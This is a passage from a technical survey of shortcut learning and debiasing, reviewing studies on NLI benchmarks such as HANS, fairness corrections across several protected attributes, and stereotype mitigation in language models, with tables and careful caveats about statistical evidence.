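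The shortcut also keeps more influence after training has finished. When the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, the final weight on a cluster's direction has the size

w = πμ / (v + πμ²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, μ is the distance of its centre from zero, and v is the average variance within clusters. With μ = 1 and v = 0.5, a cluster holding 47.5% of the data gets a weight of 0.49 and one holding 2.5% gets 0.05. If the examples in each cluster were identical, v would be 0 and both weights would be 1. The imbalance therefore depends on variation within the clusters as well as on their sizes. Lim and colleagues found that it can persist even when training penalises large margins, as spectral decoupling does.

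Lim and colleagues' analysis explains a preference for shortcuts but not competition between them. With squared error, each direction's error shrinks at its own rate regardless of the others, so learning a fast cue does not hold back the learning of a slow one. They also did not test what happens when a developer removes one of several shortcuts.

### Measured changes in weight

Alavi also changed one cue at a time and measured how much the network's score moved, to distinguish a change in weight from a loss of support. In the Waterbirds experiment, covering the watermark increased the effect of swapping the background from 4.4 to 5.0 and the effect of swapping the bird from 9.3 to 11.2. The background's effect stayed roughly constant relative to the bird's, at 47% before and 45% after, so the change looks like a rescaling.

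Results with CLIP's image encoder support the same conclusion for a model with fixed features. When Alavi trained only a new last layer, covering the watermark barely changed the background's effect (5.5 to 5.6), and covering the background slightly reduced the watermark's (5.6 to 4.9). Accuracy still fell by 10.3 points on images with a flipped background and by 6.7 points on images with a flipped watermark. Lost support best explains these drops.

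When Alavi fine-tuned the whole encoder, the background effect grew from 2.6 to 4.1 and the watermark effect from 2.6 to 4.0. Accuracy fell less, by 6.1 and 3.6 points. Fine-tuning can change the features themselves, so these networks may have learned to detect the remaining shortcut better. But the scale of the scores varies between training runs, and Alavi warns against comparing their sizes directly.

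One run of the cat and dog experiment gives the clearest sign of a real shift. After standard training, the network barely used the faint stripes. Randomising them moved its score by 0.08, less than the 0.93 caused by an edit known to be irrelevant. Once the other three shortcuts were covered, randomising the stripes moved the score by 2.97, while the largest effect of an irrelevant edit fell to 0.26. A common rescaling would have moved both effects in the same direction, so it cannot explain this result. The network had begun to use the stripes, and a test for that shortcut before the correction would not have detected a problem.

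## Debiasing experiments in natural language inference

Language researchers observed whac-a-mole effects before Li and colleagues named them. In natural language inference (NLI), a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. By 2020, experiments had shown that correcting for one shortcut in this task could lower scores on tests of other shortcuts.

### The task and its shortcuts

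An NLI model reads two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels. Given the premise "A couple sits in the grass", the hypothesis "People are outside" is an entailment, because it must be true. "The couple are married" is neutral, because it may or may not be true, and "Nobody is outside" is a contradiction.

Most of the experiments below use MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), which has 392,702 training pairs. An older dataset, SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference), has 549,362. For both, annotators received a premise and a label and wrote a hypothesis to match. Their habits left shortcuts in the data. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, tried to correct three of them:

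- **Word overlap.** Hypotheses that reuse the premise's words are often entailments.
- **Partial input.** The hypothesis alone often gives the label away. Words such as "nobody" and "no", for example, are common in contradictions. A model that saw only the hypotheses labelled 60.4% of MNLI test pairs correctly.
- **Sentence length.** Entailed hypotheses tend to be short and neutral ones long. A classifier that knew only the lengths of the two sentences was right 41.3% of the time, 6.1 points better than always choosing the most common label.

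### HANS and the two standard corrections

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen released in 2019, measures reliance on word overlap. In each of its 30,000 pairs, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, but the premise entails the hypothesis in only half of them. For example, "The actor was paid by the judge" does not entail "The actor paid the judge". HANS combines neutral and contradiction into a single label, non-entailment. A model that relied entirely on overlap would answer "entailment" every time and score 50%, because it would be right on every entailment pair and wrong on all the others.

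Both standard corrections start with a bias-only model, whose only inputs are features of the shortcut, such as the share of hypothesis words that appear in the premise. For training pair i, this model assigns probability bᵢ(y) to each label y, so bᵢ(yᵢ) is its probability for the correct label, yᵢ.

**Reweighting** gives each pair the weight αᵢ = 1 − bᵢ(yᵢ). The loss for a batch is Σ αᵢℓᵢ / Σ αᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the ordinary loss on pair i.

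**Product of experts** combines the bias-only model's probabilities with the main model's probabilities pᵢ during training:

p̂ᵢ = softmax(log pᵢ + log bᵢ).

Training compares p̂ᵢ with the correct label but changes only the main model. At test time, the main model works alone.

Suppose the bias-only model gives a pair with high overlap a 90% chance of entailment and 5% for each other label. If entailment is correct, reweighting gives the pair a weight of 0.1. In a product of experts, the combined prediction already gives entailment a 90% probability before the main model has learned anything, so the main model learns little from the pair. If neutral is correct, reweighting gives the pair a weight of 0.95. In a product of experts, the main model must favour neutral over entailment by at least 18 to 1 to bring the combined probability of neutral to 50%. Both methods therefore make the main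 model learn mostly from pairs where the shortcut is misleading.

A correction for one shortcut may fail to transfer to another, leaving the other shortcut's errors unchanged. It may instead do active harm by raising those errors above their level under standard training, and only this counts as amplification.

### Correcting one shortcut and testing for others

Liu and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on MNLI. They applied each correction to each shortcut, then tried three ways of correcting all the shortcuts together.

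| Shortcut corrected | Method | HANS | Partial-input test | Length test | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard training | 63.8% | 73.9% | 82.2% | 83.5% |
| Overlap | Reweighting | 69.2% | 70.6% | 82.3% | 84.2% |
| Overlap | Product of experts | 71.0% | 70.1% | 81.7% | 82.8% |
| Partial input | Reweighting | 65.7% | 74.7% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
| Partial input | Product of experts | 63.8% | 73.0% | 81.1% | 83.3% |
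| Length | Reweighting | 56.9% | 75.2% | 82.6% | 80.3% |
| Length | Product of experts | 59.5% | 73.3% | 82.7% | 80.9% |
| All three | Weights multiplied | 54.6% | 71.7% | 82.6% | 84.0% |
| All three | One product with all bias-only models | 61.5% | 70.4% | 79.9% | 81.2% |
| All three | Ensemble of three reweighted models | 72.5% | 73.9% | 83.1% | 84.5% |

Correcting for overlap with a product of experts raised the HANS score from 63.8% to 71.0% but lowered the partial-input score from 73.9% to 70.1%. The partial-input test has only about 370 pairs, so that drop amounts to 14 of them. On a second partial-input test with 3,200 pairs, the same correction lowered the score by 0.8 points, and reweighting lowered it by 1.3. These drops are weak evidence that correcting for overlap harms performance on partial-input tests.

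Correcting for length had a larger effect, lowering the HANS score to 56.9% with reweighting and 59.5% with a product of experts. HANS is large enough that the choice of test pairs matters little, but scores on it vary a lot between training runs. Liu and colleagues trained each model with three random seeds and reported the median, with no measure of spread.

Other studies show how much HANS accuracy varies between seeds. With standard training, Alavi obtained a mean of 59.0% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found much more variation in one part of the non-entailment half, where accuracy over five seeds averaged 38.9% with a standard deviation of 18.8 points. That part is a sixth of HANS, so its variation alone could shift the total by about 3 points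 between runs. The fall of 6.9 points under reweighting is probably real, but the fall of 4.3 points under a product of experts is less certain.

These results suggest that correcting for length does harm, but not necessarily by making the model rely more on overlap. HANS hypotheses are seldom longer than their premises, so the length cue would usually favour entailment. Removing it could lower accuracy on the entailment half because the model loses a shortcut that pointed to the right answer. Separate scores for the two halves would help settle this, but Liu and colleagues report only the total. Both length corrections also cut MNLI accuracy by about 3 points, so they may have damaged the model more generally.

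### Combining the three corrections

The benefits of the corrections did not reliably add up. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the three weights for each training pair, the HANS score fell to 54.6%, lower than with any single correction. One possible reason is that a pair keeps a high weight only if all three shortcuts are misleading. A pair that contradicts the overlap shortcut might have an overlap weight of 0.95. But if its label is easy to predict from the hypothesis alone (0.1) and its length is uninformative (0.65), the combined weight is about 0.06. The model then learns little from a pair that could have reduced its reliance on overlap.

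Adding all three bias-only models to one product of experts gave 61.5%, also below standard training. Training a separate reweighted model for each shortcut and combining the three as an ensemble gave the best result, 72.5% on HANS. The ensemble fell below standard training on only one of seven challenge tests, by half a point.

The experiment did not include an ensemble of three uncorrected models, so part of the gain might come from ensembling itself. Ensembling does not always help on HANS. In a separate experiment with RoBERTa-large, an ensemble of three uncorrected copies scored 77.5%, while a single copy scored 79.6%. However, that experiment used a stronger model and more training data, so the same may not hold here.

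Using a stronger model helped about as much as the best correction. RoBERTa-base scored 72.0% on HANS without any correction and beat BERT on every other challenge test too. Training it on four NLI datasets instead of one raised its HANS score to 77.0%. Neither change reduced reliance on one shortcut while increasing reliance on another, perhaps because both helped the model learn the task itself.

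### The other end of the overlap scale

A correction that works on HANS may cover only part of the overlap shortcut. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) measured overlap as the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise. They trained BERT on MNLI and tested it on SNLI pairs grouped by overlap.

| Overlap | Accuracy on entailment | Accuracy on non-entailment |
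|---|---|---|
| All words | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% |
| Above 0 and under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% |
| No words | 61.6% | 95.2% |

The familiar shortcut, predicting entailment when word overlap is high, had a strong effect only when every hypothesis word appeared in the premise. When overlap was low, the model made the opposite mistake and labelled many entailments as non-entailment. Rajaee and colleagues call this reverse word-overlap bias.

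They tested three corrections, each with three seeds:

- **Long tuning** trains the model for 20 passes through the data instead of three.
- **Forgettable examples** gives the trained model extra practice on about 66,000 pairs that a much simpler model never learned, or learned once and then forgot.
- **Product of experts** uses a very small language model in place of one built from overlap features.

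| Method | HANS, non-entailment half | HANS, entailment half | HANS, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 29.3% | 98.5% | 63.9% |
| Long tuning | 32.6% | 99.0% | 65.8% |
| Forgettable examples | 55.9% | 91.8% | 73.8% |
| Product of experts | 62.2% | 71.6% | 66.9% |

All three methods raised accuracy on non-entailments with high overlap, but on entailments with low overlap, the corrected models did about as badly as the uncorrected one. The gains therefore failed to transfer between two values of the same cue.

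The table also shows that a correction can move errors from one label to the other. The product of experts gained 32.9 points on the non-entailment half but lost 26.9 on the entailment half, so the total rose by only 3.0. Part of the non-entailment gain came from predicting "entailment" less often whenever overlap was complete.

Rajaee and colleagues also tested whether the forgettable examples helped because they included direct counterexamples to the shortcut. They deleted all 782 non-entailment pairs with complete overlap from the extra training set. BERT still scored 50.3% on the non-entailment half of HANS, compared with 29.3% after standard training. The correction must have come mainly from other examples, so it is hard to predict from the training data which shortcuts a method like this will correct.

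The overlap shortcut seems to come from training on NLI, not from BERT's pretraining. When Rajaee and colleagues posed the task as filling in a missing word, BERT scored similarly on the two halves of HANS before any NLI training (57.5% and 53.1%). After fewer than 100 NLI examples, it scored 98.3% on the entailment half and 3.3% on the non-entailment half.

### What corrected models use instead

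HANS scores show which errors a model makes, but not what it relies on after a correction. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, built six tasks to measure this. Three used pairs of number sequences and three pairs of English sentences. Each task contained two planted shortcuts that were independent of each other. One was a token that indicated the label, such as the number 1 somewhere in a sequence. The other was a match between the two inputs, such as the same final number in both sequences.

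They corrected BERT for the token shortcut only, using three methods: reweighting, a product of experts and confidence regularisation. Confidence regularisation trains a new model to imitate the uncorrected one, but with less confidence on examples that the shortcut makes easy. They then measured how often each model's answers agreed with each shortcut. Agreement of 50% means the shortcut had no influence.

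Reweighting and a product of experts each reduced agreement with the token shortcut from 85–99% to about 50%. The table shows agreement with the uncovered overlap shortcut, averaged over five seeds.

| Task | Standard training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which first number is greater | 53.4% | 59.0% | 60.3% | 58.7% |
| Which sum of five numbers is greater | 60.6% | 90.4% | 62.7% | 56.3% |
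| Whether either sum is divisible by 7, 11 or 13 | 68.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 76.0% |
| Synonyms or antonyms | 75.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 82.5% |
| Statements with "and" and "or" | 63.7% | 90.4% | 74.6% | 62.7% |
| What a pronoun refers to | 72.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 65.2% |

Reweighting and the product of experts increased agreement with the overlap shortcut in all six tasks. In three of those tasks, the corrected model followed the shortcut almost every time. Confidence regularisation increased agreement in only three tasks. Ravichander and colleagues report that their conclusions also held for DeBERTa-large, a newer model.

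This is the clearest evidence of active harm among the NLI studies, because the remaining shortcut, the overlap cue, came to determine more of the model's answers. It does not prove that the model gave the overlap cue more weight. That cue may have kept its old weight and decided more answers only because the token cue no longer outweighed it. Either way, users get a model that has replaced one misleading cue with another.

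The corrections rarely taught the models more about the task. On pairs with neither shortcut, reweighting changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in five of the six tasks and lowered it by 2.9 points in the sixth. A product of experts raised accuracy on synonyms from 67.6% to 70.1% but lowered it from 100% to 93.8% on statements with "and" and "or".

Ravichander and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the token cue as the only shortcut. On the easiest number task, both methods raised accuracy on pairs without the shortcut from 86.7% to about 95%. On the divisibility and pronoun tasks, accuracy stayed near 50% regardless of the method. A correction can make a shortcut useless to a model, but the model may still be unable to learn the core feature.

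### Shortcuts that remain in the representations

Debiasing a model's answers can also make the shortcut easier to detect inside the model. Mendelson and Belinkov trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, on the internal features of BERT models with and without debiasing. The probe predicted whether every word in the hypothesis appeared in the premise.

They scored each probe by compression, defined as

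C = bits needed to encode the answers without the features / bits needed with them.

The data contained equal numbers of pairs with and without complete overlap, so encoding one answer without the features takes 1 bit. Higher compression (C) means the probe could extract the shortcut more easily. On MNLI, compression was 1.9 for BERT before NLI training and 3.2 after standard training. For corrected models it ranged from 3.6 to 4.9, and at 4.9 the probe needed only about 0.2 bits per pair. All the corrected models also did better than the standard model on HANS pairs where overlap was flipped.

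In six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, the methods that improved test scores most also tended to make the shortcut easier to read. Mendelson and Belinkov found the same pattern within a single reweighting method, which multiplies the loss by (1 − b)^γ. Compression increased as they raised γ from 1 to 4 to strengthen the correction. On SNLI, however, two of the seven corrected models had lower compression than the standard model.

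These results concern the shortcut the methods had corrected, so they show neither a failure to transfer nor active harm from another shortcut. They also don't show that the models still relied on overlap to answer. Ravichander and colleagues warn that a probe can find information a model ignores, and a model may need to detect overlap to avoid being misled by it. But if information about overlap remains in the features, later training on biased data could bring the shortcut back.

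### Rewriting the training sentences

Alavi tested a broader approach, in which a language model rewrote MNLI pairs and a second model checked that each rewrite kept the original label. The 12 kinds of rewrite included increasing or reducing word overlap, adding or removing negation, lengthening or shortening the hypothesis, and changing names or style. Alavi then compared training on all 12 kinds with three procedures that selected among them. The first chose the kinds that changed the classifier's scores most, the second started from the classifier's mistakes, and the third used an adversary model trained to find rewrites that changed the classifier's predictions.

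| Training of BERT | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.0% | 84.6% |
| All 12 kinds of rewrite | 64.7% | 84.5% |
| Selected from the model's mistakes | 62.8% | 84.5% |
| Selected by effect on the model's scores | 62.4% | 84.5% |
| Selected by a learned adversary | 62.3% | 84.8% |
| Product of experts for overlap | 69.8% | 83.3% |

Each figure is an average over three seeds, and the rewriting methods had comparable amounts of training. Using every kind of rewrite worked at least as well as using any selection of them, so identifying BERT's shortcuts brought no benefit here. With two other models, DeBERTa-v3-base and Qwen2.5-0.5B, the selection methods and the full set gave similar results.

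The learned adversary added one kind of rewrite at a time, and the first it selected in every run made hypotheses longer. After that step, the HANS score fell from 59.0% to 56.6%. It rose to 62.3% once the model had trained on six selections. Alavi calls the first step a whac-a-mole effect. Liu and colleagues also found that correcting for length lowered the HANS score.

Both the fall and the recovery have other possible explanations. Of all the kinds of rewrite, longer hypotheses most often changed the correct label without the checking model detecting the change, so the first step also added wrong labels to the training data. The recovery may have come from longer training. When Alavi trained with a single adversary for the same total number of steps, without accumulating selections, the HANS score also reached 62.3%. Training on all 12 kinds of rewrite for a third as many steps gave only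 59.4%.

The product of experts, which used features designed for the overlap shortcut, was still about 5 points better on HANS than any rewriting method. Training on the rewrites was unlikely to match it, because at most 2.1% of those that passed the check combined complete overlap with non-entailment, the case that HANS tests. But the product of experts made the model slightly more sensitive to irrelevant changes in wording. Rewrites of test pairs changed 11.8% of its predictions, compared with 10.9% under standard training and 8.8% after training on all 12 kinds of rewrite.

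### Language models facing five shortcuts at once

Newer language models can do NLI from instructions alone, without training on a dataset such as MNLI. Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Pushing the Multi-Bias Elimination Boundary of LLMs*, tested four of them on 12,000 sentence pairs, each containing five shortcuts. The hypothesis was much shorter than the premise, shared most of its words with it, had a similar meaning, and used "he" for someone in an occupation held mostly by men. One of the two sentences also contained a speculative word such as "might". All five shortcuts favour "entailment", which is correct for only a third of the pairs.

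| Model | HANS | Five shortcuts, no correction | Batch calibration | CMBE, three known shortcuts | CMBE, four known shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 83.8% | 49.1% | 57.8% | 57.6% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.4% | 38.0% | 47.6% | 49.4% | 51.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75.4% | 40.8% | 47.5% | 50.4% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.8% | 34.2% | 40.3% | 46.7% | 54.8% |

Without correction, the models scored far lower on the new test than on HANS, and most of their errors were on neutral and contradiction pairs. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because HANS has two labels and the new test has three, so guessing gives 50% on HANS and 33% on the new test. All four models are much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026.

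Some of the neutral labels are debatable too. In one example, the premise describes Emerson, a judge, considering the details of an art exhibit, and the hypothesis is that "he" could consider them. Sun and colleagues label the pair neutral because the premise does not give Emerson's gender. A reader who assumes that "he" refers to Emerson would label it entailment, so some of the models' errors may come from a different reading of the pronoun.

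Sun and colleagues also proposed a correction, causal effect estimation-guided multi-bias elimination (CMBE), which adjusts a model's output probabilities without retraining it. For each known shortcut, the developer collects pairs that contain it, with equal numbers of each label, and averages the model's predicted probabilities. An unbiased model should average ⅓ for each label, so the estimated effect of shortcut k is

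effect(k) = average prediction on pairs with shortcut k − (⅓, ⅓, ⅓).

When a test pair contains several known shortcuts, CMBE subtracts a weighted sum of their effects from the model's prediction. It sets the weights using a further 90 examples, each containing at least two known shortcuts. This avoids estimating every combination separately, but assumes that the effects are additive.

CMBE improved all four models, and always by more when given four shortcuts rather than three. Batch calibration, a simpler method, achieved much of the gain for three of the models. It needs no list of shortcuts and only corrects a model's overall bias toward certain labels. All five cues favour entailment, so almost any method that makes a model predict "entailment" less often would help on two thirds of the test.

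The same design prevents the benchmark from detecting a whac-a-mole effect. On neutral and contradiction pairs, all five shortcuts are misleading, so removing any one of them takes away evidence for the wrong answer. The benchmark has no pairs where one shortcut is aligned and another is flipped.

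## Fairness studies with several protected attributes

Fairness researchers have studied whether making a model treat men and women more equally makes it treat racial or age groups less equally, a question close to the whac-a-mole claim. Sex, race and age are protected attributes, meaning that law or policy forbids discrimination based on them.

### How a protected attribute differs from a shortcut

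A protected attribute can act as a shortcut. If most high earners in the training data are men, a model that predicts income can use sex as evidence, and will then underestimate some women's incomes. But an attribute may also carry real information about the task, as sex does in predicting breast cancer, which is more common in women.

Fairness measures also differ from shortcut measures in that they compare outcomes between groups of people and do not test which cues the model used. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, studied a classifier of skin conditions that was worse at recognising acne in older patients. Its internal features contained a lot of information about age, and acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. Yet when the researchers varied how much age information the features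 held, the disparity did not change significantly, so a shortcut was probably not the cause. Conversely, Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026), in *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, warn that comparing outcomes may fail to detect a model's reliance on a shortcut.

If a correction for sex widens the gap between racial groups, some people get worse outcomes, but the model is not necessarily using race more.

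### Eleven methods on five datasets

Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, applied 11 correction methods to one attribute at a time and measured fairness for the other. They used five datasets to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 (Adult), whether a defendant will reoffend (Compas), whether a customer will miss a payment (Default), and how much healthcare a person will use (Mep15 and Mep16). The datasets range from 7,214 to 48,843 people. The two attributes are sex and age in Default, and sex and race in the rest.

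The three fairness measures compare a privileged group with an unprivileged one. All are absolute values, so 0 is perfectly fair:

- **Statistical parity difference** is the gap between the groups' rates of favourable predictions, such as "high income".
- **Equal opportunity difference** is the same gap among people whose correct label is favourable.
- **Average odds difference** averages that gap with the one among people whose correct label is unfavourable.

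Correcting each attribute in each dataset gives ten tasks. Chen and colleagues tested each method on every task with four types of model and three measures, which makes 120 scenarios per method, and averaged the results for each scenario over 20 random splits of the data. The table shows how often unfairness on the other attribute rose.

| Method | What it changes | Unfairness rose | Rose with a large effect |
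|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | weights of training examples | 49.2% | 2.5% |
| Disparate impact remover | feature values | 54.2% | 1.7% |
| Meta fair classifier | training objective | 81.7% | 69.2% |
| Adversarial debiasing | training objective | 64.2% | 40.0% |
| Prejudice remover | training objective | 70.8% | 45.0% |
| Equalised odds processing | predictions | 22.5% | 3.3% |
| Calibrated equalised odds | predictions | 37.5% | 4.2% |
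| Reject option classification | uncertain predictions | 85.0% | 68.3% |
| Fair-SMOTE | adds synthetic training examples | 88.3% | 63.3% |
| MAAT | combines an accurate model with a fair one | 29.2% | 4.2% |
| FairMask | attribute values at test time | 50.0% | 18.3% |
| Average | | 57.5% | 29.1% |

A method with no real effect would raise measured unfairness about half the time, so the average of 57.5% is not far above chance. The last column is more informative because it counts only large increases. An effect counts as large if it is statistically significant and Cliff's δ is at least 0.428. Across all pairings of a corrected run with an uncorrected run, δ is the share in which the corrected run is less fair minus the share in which it is fairer. If a method did nothing and the runs were independent, a harmful effect this large would appear about 1% of the time. Reweighting and the disparate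 impact remover have rates close to that. Five other methods each have a rate of 40% or more, and together they account for nearly nine tenths of the large increases.

Reject option classification shows how the harm can arise. It gives favourable predictions to unprivileged people, and unfavourable ones to privileged people, when the model is unsure. Suppose four equally large groups receive favourable predictions at these rates, and a correction for sex moves some from non-white men to white women:

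| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 50% | 50% |
| Non-white men | 40% | 30% |
| White women | 30% | 40% |
| Non-white women | 20% | 20% |

The gap between men and women falls from 20 points to 10, while the gap between white and non-white people grows from 10 points to 20. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found a similar zero-sum pattern more widely in tabular data, where corrections tended to help disadvantaged groups and harm privileged ones.

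Chen and colleagues also corrected both attributes at once and measured the largest gap between any two subgroups, such as white men and non-white women. MAAT narrowed this gap in 98.3% of scenarios, reweighting in 90.0%, and reject option classification in only 6.7%. Averaged over all methods, correcting both attributes reduced accuracy about as much as correcting one (2.4% versus 2.1%), but it reduced the F1 score, which gives more weight to the rarer class, about twice as much (1.7% versus 0.8%).

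### Correlation between the attributes

Chen and colleagues expected less harm when the privileged groups overlap. If every man in a dataset were white and every woman non-white, correcting for sex would also correct for race. In the example above, a strong positive correlation between being male and being white would leave few non-white men and white women whose predictions the method could exchange.

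Their results are consistent with this. Across the ten tasks, the share of scenarios with harm tended to be lower when the attributes overlapped more (rank correlation −0.64, statistically significant).

| Dataset | Correlation between attributes | Scenarios with harm, averaged over both tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.101 | 50.8% |
| Compas | 0.068 | 37.1% |
| Mep15 | −0.015 | 69.3% |
| Mep16 | −0.016 | 50.0% |
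| Default | −0.069 | 80.3% |

This is weak evidence, though. The two tasks from each dataset share one correlation value, so there are effectively only five data points. Over those five, the rank correlation is −0.5, and a correlation at least that strong in either direction would arise by chance about 45% of the time. The datasets' correlation values are also all close to zero, and Mep15 and Mep16 differ by 19 points in harm despite having almost the same value.

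Even when two disadvantages overlap, correcting for only one can harm people who have only the other. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the example of being a woman and caring for children, which are correlated and can both lower pay. A correction based only on gender may disadvantage men who care for children.

### The choice of method

In *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with seven methods and six types of model. Fair-SMOTE and FairGenerate, which both create synthetic training examples, roughly doubled unfairness on the other attribute on two of the three measures and raised it by 38% to 50% on the third. The other five methods changed it by less than 4% on average.

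One of the five gentler methods, CoT-Opt, reduced average odds difference on the target attribute by 58.1%, compared with 12.9% for Fair-SMOTE, and changed each measure on the other attribute by at most 0.4%. It alters only the recorded attribute of selected training examples. Xiao and colleagues argue that synthetic examples cause more side effects because they alter the relationships between all the features and the label.

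A method whose average effect is near zero can still do harm in individual scenarios. Chen and colleagues found that FairMask changed unfairness on the other attribute by at most 3.5% on average, but that unfairness increased by a large amount in 18.3% of scenarios. Increases and decreases may have cancelled out in the average.

### Stereotypes in language models

Fairness studies of language models often compare the probabilities a model assigns to different sentences. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on StereoSet, a collection of short contexts, each with a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated continuation. The stereotypes concern gender, profession, race or religion.

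They corrected one category at a time with four methods. Logit steering removes a direction associated with the stereotype from the model's activations at one layer, and activation patching does the same at five layers. BiasEdit changes some of the model's weights, and prompt debiasing adds an instruction to avoid the stereotype. They ran 160 experiments in total and scored each one on all four categories.

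Their main score, ICAT, combines bias with coherence:

ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50.

SS is the percentage of examples where the model scores the stereotype higher than the anti-stereotype, ideally 50. LMS is the percentage where it scores at least one of those two higher than the unrelated sentence, ideally 100.

The score for the targeted category improved significantly in 20.6% of experiments, and scores for the other categories worsened significantly in 31.5% of 480 comparisons. Chand and colleagues describe some significant improvements in other categories but give no matching figure for them. BiasEdit produced the largest reductions in untargeted stereotyping, though in one of those cases coherence fell by more than 20%.

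A model's ICAT score can fall without any increase in stereotyping, because it also falls when the LMS does. A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 scores 72. If its LMS drops to 80 and its SS stays at 60, it scores 64. The corrections also often failed to reduce stereotyping in the category they targeted. BiasEdit succeeded in 72.5% of runs, but the other three methods did so in only 35% to 45%. Many of the side effects may therefore reflect general damage to the model rather than a successful correction that shifted bias elsewhere.

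In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) successfully corrected gender bias in three models by training them on preferred and rejected answers to questions about gender. They then tested the models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. Half the questions are ambiguous, so the correct answer is "unknown" or similar. The rest provide enough information to answer.

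Overall accuracy rose in every category for all three models. But on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, it fell by 11.0 points for Mistral 7B, 14.3 for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.4 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On answerable questions about appearance, it rose by 25.1, 20.3 and 8.8 points, respectively. The models may have become less willing to answer "unknown" to questions about appearance, which would raise accuracy on the answerable questions and lower it on the ambiguous ones. Paraschou and colleagues measured accuracy but not whether the wrong answers followed stereotypes, so the fall does not necessarily mean that the models became more prejudiced about appearance.

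### Corrections that helped other categories

*A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found mostly beneficial side effects. Its method, HEIMAT, first uses prompts to identify which groups a model associates with a situation. It then builds sets of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, and trains the model to make the same predictions across each set.

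Lan and colleagues corrected only gender and race bias in three English and two French models. They tested the models on CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model prefers the more stereotyped of two sentences. A score of 50% is ideal.

| Untargeted category | BERT before | BERT after | Models that moved closer to 50%, out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 59.9% | 54.1% | 4 |
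| Nationality | 62.9% | 64.2% | 2 |
| Religion | 71.4% | 43.8% | 5 |
| Age | 55.2% | 63.2% | 4 |
| Sexual orientation | 67.9% | 45.2% | 4 |
| Physical appearance | 63.5% | 58.7% | 3 |
| Disability | 61.7% | 58.3% | 4 |

Of the 35 scores, 26 moved closer to 50% and nine moved away. Lan and colleagues suggest that different social biases are correlated inside a model, so reducing the main ones also partly reduces the rest. Chand and colleagues also describe biases as entangled, but use this to explain harmful side effects. So entanglement alone does not predict whether reducing one bias will reduce or increase another.

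The training objective may help explain the difference. HEIMAT trains a model to give similar predictions whichever group a prompt mentions, and this behavior might generalize to groups outside the training prompts. Removing a single direction from the activations does not train the model to treat groups similarly in general. However, the studies also used different models and tests, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the objective.

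Results also depend on the pair of attributes. *FairEnc* (2026) applied one method to a glaucoma detection model. Correcting gender and ethnicity together worked better than correcting either alone, but correcting race and language together worked worse than correcting either alone.

### Could the side effects be chance?

Random variation can bias these scores. Suppose a model has no true gap between two racial groups, but the measured gap is 2 points in every run, favouring one group in half the runs and the other in the rest. The average absolute gap is 2 points. If a correction for sex makes the predictions less stable and the gaps grow to 4 points, measured unfairness doubles, although neither group does worse on average. If the gaps are normally distributed, doubling their standard deviation gives a Cliff's δ of about 0.41, just below the threshold for a large effect.

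Some of the harm that Chen and colleagues measured could arise this way. This is unlikely to explain all of the harm, because several methods caused almost no large increases on the same data and measures. And if the models themselves are unstable, people subject to any one of them still face that model's larger gap.

Most models in the HEIMAT results began well above 50% on CrowS-Pairs, the ideal score. A model that chose between sentences at random would also score close to 50%, so more random choices would have looked like an improvement. Scores moved closer to the ideal in 22 of the 28 cases that started more than 5 points from it, and in four of the seven that started nearer. BERT's average on a standard set of language tasks barely changed (79.2 before and 79.1 after), so general damage to the model is not an obvious explanation. But Lan and colleagues report no repeated runs or error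 bars.

Small test sets add more noise. StereoSet has 976 examples about race but only 78 about religion, so one changed preference can move the religion ICAT score by up to 2.6 points, compared with 0.2 for race. Chand and colleagues found the largest side effects, both beneficial and harmful, for religion, and acknowledge that the small number of examples may have exaggerated them. If the significance tests are sound, chance alone would still produce a rate of significant declines far below 31.5%.

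Correlated attributes can also create apparent side effects. *FairLLaVA* (2026) found that correcting a medical image model for one attribute sometimes improved the score for a second attribute more than correcting for the second attribute directly. Age distributions in the data differed by sex and race, and the score combined fairness with accuracy. When the analysis held the other attributes fixed, for example by comparing age groups within one race and gender, the correction aimed at an attribute generally reduced that attribute's gap the most.

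## Methods that target several shortcuts together

Under the additive rule, a correction stops shifting errors from one shortcut to another once it covers enough of the shortcuts. Developers have tried to reach that point by labelling every shortcut, editing every cue in the training images, and using methods that search for shortcuts automatically.

### Labels for every shortcut

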